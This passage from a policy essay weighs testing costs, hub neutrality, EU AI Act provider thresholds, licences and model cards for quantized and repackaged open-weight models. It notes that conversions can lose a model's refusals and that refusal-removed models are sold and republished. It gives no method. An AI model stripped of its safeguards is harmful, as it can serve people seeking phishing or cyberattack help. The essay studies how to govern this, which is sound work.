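The 391-prompt test of an 8-billion-parameter model described earlier takes about 40 minutes. If 10,000 people download the file, that is about a quarter of a second of computing for each of them, but one repackager has to run the whole test, usually without pay.

The work grows with the number of files. Testing an 8-billion-parameter model in 23 formats, as many as one repackager offers for a small Qwen model, would take about five hours if each file ran as fast as the 4-bit version and the repackager tested the original only once. A volunteer would also have to investigate false alarms. If the test wrongly failed 5 per cent of sound files, and the results were independent, there would be a 69 per cent chance of at least one false alarm among 23 sound files. Files made from the same model would probably fail together,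 so the chance should be lower than that.

llama.cpp's maintainers could automate the test, which would save labour but not computing. They would also have to keep the prompts up to date and answer complaints about them. Since Hugging Face employs the core team, it could pay for this work if it wanted to. Volunteers are more likely to accept controls that cost almost nothing, such as a warning about a missing calibration matrix or an altered template.

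Some repairs also cost users memory. Someone whose laptop can barely hold an ordinary 4-bit copy won't choose a much larger repaired one.

### Hubs and their need to look neutral

A hub could spread the cost of testing over all its users, but it depends on uploaders trusting it to treat them equally. That trust has become more delicate since September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that developers would remain free to choose their own models, chips and hosting companies, and said that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models.

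The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use that control to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Until then, and probably afterwards, any test that blocks files will attract suspicion. If the test failed a competitor's models more often, or a format that runs best on a competitor's chips, people would reasonably ask whether safety was the real motive. Publishing the test and its results without blocking anything would be easier to defend.

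A hub may add controls because politicians or business partners demand them, even if few of its users do. In July 2026, a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children from exploitation. Civitai's ban came after pressure from payment processors, which didn't want to be associated with that kind of material.

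Controls adopted under pressure can be patchy. Stokel-Walker reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. In October it took down one marketed for cyberattacks but left up similar ones, including others from the same uploader. It did not explain the difference, so uploaders can't easily tell what rule to follow.

### Hosts and their customers

Hosts have a commercial reason to keep controls cheap, because many offer the same open-weight models and customers can switch to a cheaper host. If computing makes up half of a host's costs, running the 1-billion-parameter guard model described earlier alongside Qwen4 would raise its total costs by about 13 to 17 per cent. A probe would add almost nothing, so it is a more realistic default for a host that competes on price.

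Some customers will pay to have fewer safeguards. One commercial AI service in 10a Labs' study commissioned a model with its refusals removed and sells access to several others like it. Community accounts then published 73 copies of the commissioned model.

Business customers are the most likely buyers of tested models. A company running a counselling chatbot would suffer if a compressed model gave dangerous advice, and a 40-minute test costs little compared with building the product. The company could ask its host or supplier for refusal test results for the exact file it uses, or run the test itself. The closest commercial examples so far are files that a large company vouches for, such as Google's own 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and the signed models in Nvidia's catalogue. Signatures don't show whether a model refuses harmful requests, though, and it is unclear how many buyers would pay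 extra for test results.

Even if many did, their contracts would protect mainly their own users. Most people at risk from a model that writes phishing messages are not customers of the repackager, the hub or the host, and none of those companies loses a sale when someone falls for one of the messages. Unless the law makes someone in the chain responsible for that harm, the victims' interests will have little influence on which controls get built.

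## Legal responsibility and the power of gatekeepers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a large model must document it and, if the model is powerful enough, manage its risks. Someone who quantizes and republishes the model almost never takes on those duties, and neither does the hub that hosts the file.

### Who counts as a provider

The main duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language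 or turn text into images or video.

A developer who uploads a model to a hub remains its provider. If the developer later quantizes, merges or distils that model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the developer's existing duties cover it. A different test applies when someone else makes the change.

A host that serves an open-weight model already on the EU market doesn't normally become the model's provider, because someone else supplied it first. The host may still be the provider of a chatbot or other system that it builds around the model. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. The Act may not apply to hobbyists at all, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

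### Two cases under the compute test

The Commission thinks an outsider who modifies a model should become a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model classed as having systemic risk.

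Training a typical large language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations. An outsider would have to use more than 1.2 × 10²³ operations to become its provider.

If a repackager quantizes this model using a million tokens of calibration text, the computation falls far below the threshold. The Commission gives no figures for calibration, but at roughly two operations per parameter for each token, the total is 2 × 1.7 billion × 1 million, or 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The threshold is about 36 million times higher. Searching for good scales would add only 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, even at 10,000 operations per weight.

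A fine-tune that trains all the parameters has the same P as the original training, so it passes the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens. For this model, that means more than 12 trillion:

| Change to the model | Operations | Share of original training | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Quantization, 1 million calibration tokens | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000001% | No |
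| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.8% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 13 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | 36% | Yes |

Safety repairs also fall far below the threshold. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model. At the speed the Commission assumes for one common data-centre chip, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/50,000 of the lowest fallback threshold. A repackager can therefore add a repair without taking on a provider's duties. But removing a model's refusals also usually takes too little computing to reach the threshold.

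Distillation into an existing model usually gives the same result. If the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used averaged 5,000 tokens each, training an 8-billion-parameter student on them would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of that fallback threshold. Someone who trains a student from scratch is its developer, and becomes a provider if the student qualifies as a general-purpose model.

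Merging is harder to classify. When the Commission estimates whether a merged model has systemic risk, it counts the compute used to train all the models that were combined. It doesn't explain how to apply the one-third test to a merge, which itself takes very little compute, although one of the original models may have taken a great deal to train.

The compute test is simple to apply but does not measure risk well. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of ways to improve a model after training. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and that few modifications currently pass the threshold. Its broader wording about systemic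 risk might let it act against a dangerous modification that uses little compute. However, its *General FAQ* gives the one-third figure as the specific condition, so modifiers will probably rely on it.

### What open-source developers have to do

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

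To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence can't ban commercial use or limit the number of users, but it can include proportionate safety restrictions.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Qwen4 probably falls below that threshold. With 4 billion parameters active per token, it would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach it. If its licence qualifies, the Qwen team's remaining duties concern copyright and training data. The Act's rules for general-purpose models would not require anyone to test Qwen4's refusals before or after conversion.

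### Models derived from an assessed one

Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks, and can follow a voluntary code to show that they have done so. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, include a shortcut for a model that closely resembles a "safe reference model". A company can call the new model "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

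1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the risk.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The company knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The company then no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, update its risk report every six months or publish a summary of that report. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, but a model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can also be used as the reference if there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

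A quantized copy would usually meet the second condition, because rounding tends to reduce a model's abilities. But a copy that has lost its refusals might be more dangerous than the original without being more capable, so the third condition has to rule it out. A company that never tests the copy's refusals may miss this difference. The code calls for comparisons between individual versions of a model, which is a good reason to test the 4-bit copy itself.

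Signatories also agree to choose safeguards that are robust enough for the way they release a model, and to consider the software that others may run it in. A company releasing the weights of a very powerful model could hardly ignore quantization. But the code's safety chapter doesn't apply to most models that people run on a laptop.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it.

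If a developer withdrew an open-weight model at the Commission's request, the repackagers' copies would stay online. Most repackagers aren't providers, so the Commission could not use the same power against them. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that builds products on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission if the model's provider breaks the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how. A complaint would help a chatbot maker whose model provider had withheld required documentation, but it would not help much if a repackager had caused the fault by choosing poor calibration text.

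### High-risk products and free tools

Stricter rules will apply to AI systems used for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for one of these purposes becomes the provider of the high-risk system. It must have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and help they will give.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the requirement for a written agreement, which should cover llama.cpp and vLLM. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the text, read literally, might require a recruitment company that used a volunteer's GGUF file to have a written agreement with the volunteer. In practice, the company would probably convert the model itself or buy a copy from a firm willing to sign one.

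Makers of exempt tools are only encouraged to publish documentation such as model cards, the descriptions posted with models on a hub. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028. As of June 2026, the Commission was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

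### The United States and China

American rules seem to reach converters even less. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no enforceable federal framework for developing or deploying open-weight models. Federal policy has changed quickly since then, but has focused on developers of the most advanced models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Calibrating a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one 50-millionth of that threshold. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at developers of the largest models. Neither law appears to give ordinary repackagers, hubs or engine maintainers duties of their own, though a company that also trains a very large model would have duties as its developer.

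China's 2023 Interim Measures cover both open and closed models, with an emphasis on content, intellectual property and users' rights. They regulate generative AI services, and the clearest example of a service provider is a company hosting Qwen4 for the Chinese public. It's less clear whether someone who only uploads a quantized file is providing a service, and an engine that runs privately on a laptop seems even further from the measures' main target.

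### Whether to regulate developers or modifiers

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with risky modifications. Governments could regulate the people who make them, require the original developer to prepare for them, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Modifiers know what they have changed, which is a good reason to regulate them directly. But there are thousands of them, ranging from hobbyists to multinationals, and they may know little about how the original model was made safe. The original developer usually has more money and expertise but cannot predict every change. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for developers will be necessary, along with direct rules for modifiers in cases where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

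Quantization is easier to predict than fine-tuning because most people use a handful of standard presets. A law could reasonably require developers to test their models with those presets before release and publish the results. These tests would not cover a repackager's unusual recipe or calibration text, but the repackager could compare its own results with the published ones.

Liability law could apply to someone who carelessly converts a model, without needing a compute threshold, but causation is hard to prove. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of modified models causing harm, possibly because it's hard to show that the modification was responsible. Someone hurt by bad advice from a chatbot converted to 4-bit precision would have to show that the original model would have answered differently, which would be harder if the repackager had kept no records.

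### Licences and model cards

Developers can also set rules privately. A licence gives people permission to use a model on certain terms, and an acceptable use policy lists forbidden purposes. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

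| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety information is often vague. Many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe a test or the conditions in which its safeguards fail. Popularity made no meaningful difference to how much a card covered, so developers don't seem to write better cards just because a model is downloaded often.

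These documents can easily get separated from a converted model. Llama 3.1's use policy is a separate file in the original folder, so someone who downloads a GGUF copy sees it only if the repackager includes it or links to it. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts have been sceptical of terms that people never clearly saw or accepted. A developer would therefore struggle to enforce a policy against someone who downloaded a copy without it.

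Some policies also conflict with the licence. Most Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, use Apache 2.0, a licence that grants broad rights to use and redistribute a work. Alibaba also publishes a separate usage policy, but the model cards don't mention it. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override the restrictions in such policies. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, which weakens any licence that depends on copyright.

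A distilled model can be subject to more than one licence. DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence of the Llama or Qwen model each one started from. A repackager who copies only the MIT notice would leave out the original model's terms.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that names the models that influenced a new one, describes its safety training and reports test results. They also want licences written for open-weight models, with the use policy included. A conversion tool could copy the card and the licence into the new file. This would inform honest users but would not stop dishonest ones. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that prohibited such use.

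### Hubs as regulatory access points

A regulator that can't supervise thousands of repackagers could focus on the few hubs that distribute their files. Lee and colleagues recount Gorwa and Veale's argument that hubs could be fair and proportionate places for regulators to intervene, if the hubs can get outside help analysing models. They need this help because a model, being both content and a tool with many uses, is harder to judge than a photograph.

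A law could require hubs to scan every file for malware, ask uploaders for the parent model and conversion recipe, and remove copies of a model that a regulator has recalled. Removing recalled copies would partly fill the gap in the Commission's powers, but it would depend on good records, and many uploaders don't name a parent model.

A hub with legal duties might remove too much. Suppose it expects a harmful file to cost it €100,000 in penalties, and the wrongful removal of a sound file to cost €100 in complaints. It would save money by removing any file with more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. It would remove unusual research models and files from unknown uploaders first. Large hubs could also afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the law might strengthen the firms whose power people already worry about.

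Hugging Face's links to llama.cpp and its planned sale to Nvidia make this a practical concern. Having rivals work on the same software protects against it only partly. Lee and colleagues cite research on earlier open-source alliances in which competitors cooperated, but gatekeepers often managed the relationship and firms shared information selectively.

The power to remove a file from the hub is much less serious than the power to stop it from running, because the uploader can post a removed file elsewhere. If llama.cpp accepted only files that the hub had approved, a mistaken or self-interested decision by one company would affect people who never visit its site.

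### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Secret or shifting rules | Uploaders can tailor files to the test |
| Reasons and an appeal | Uncorrected mistakes | Staff time; slower removals |
| Several independent checkers | One firm deciding alone | More computing; disagreements |
| Portable formats | Dependence on one hub or engine | Rejected files can move elsewhere |

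A hub could publish its pass mark, the kinds of request it tests and some sample prompts, while keeping the other prompts private and changing them regularly. Publishing every prompt would be fairer but would let someone train a model to refuse only those prompts. Outside auditors could inspect the private prompts to check that they didn't favour the hub's owner.

The Commission's own procedure is a useful example for hubs handling appeals. A provider who argues that its model doesn't pose systemic risk can see a draft of any rejection, respond to it and inspect the file, and the final decision must include reasons. Hubs could give similar rights to people whose uploads they block. They might need to remove malware immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

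Testing one file from each of the 226,310 GGUF repositories counted in November 2026 would take a hub about 150,000 machine-hours, if each file took the 40 minutes estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the hub wrongly failed 5 per cent of the files, it would have about 11,300 mistakes to correct. At half an hour each, correcting them would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

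Using three checkers would triple the computing but could reduce the number of appeals. If each checker wrongly rejected 5 per cent of safe files, and a file failed only when at least two of the three rejected it, the rate of wrongful failures would fall to about 0.7 per cent, or 1,600 files. If each checker caught 80 per cent of unsafe files, the same rule would catch about 90 per cent. These figures assume that the checkers make independent mistakes. Checkers using the same prompts and the same AI judge would make many of the same mistakes, so they should use different prompts and judges.

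Somebody would have to pay the checkers without controlling them, because checkers chosen and paid directly by the hub would have a reason to please it. The money could come from a levy on large hubs and hosts, or from public funding, which Lee and colleagues recommend for the software itself.

Portable formats are the most direct limit on a hub's power, but they also limit what its safety checks can achieve. Engine maintainers could keep letting their software load any valid file and show the checkers' results as a warning. An uploader who lost a dispute would then lose visibility on one site, but users could still run the file. People who want a dangerous model could run it too.
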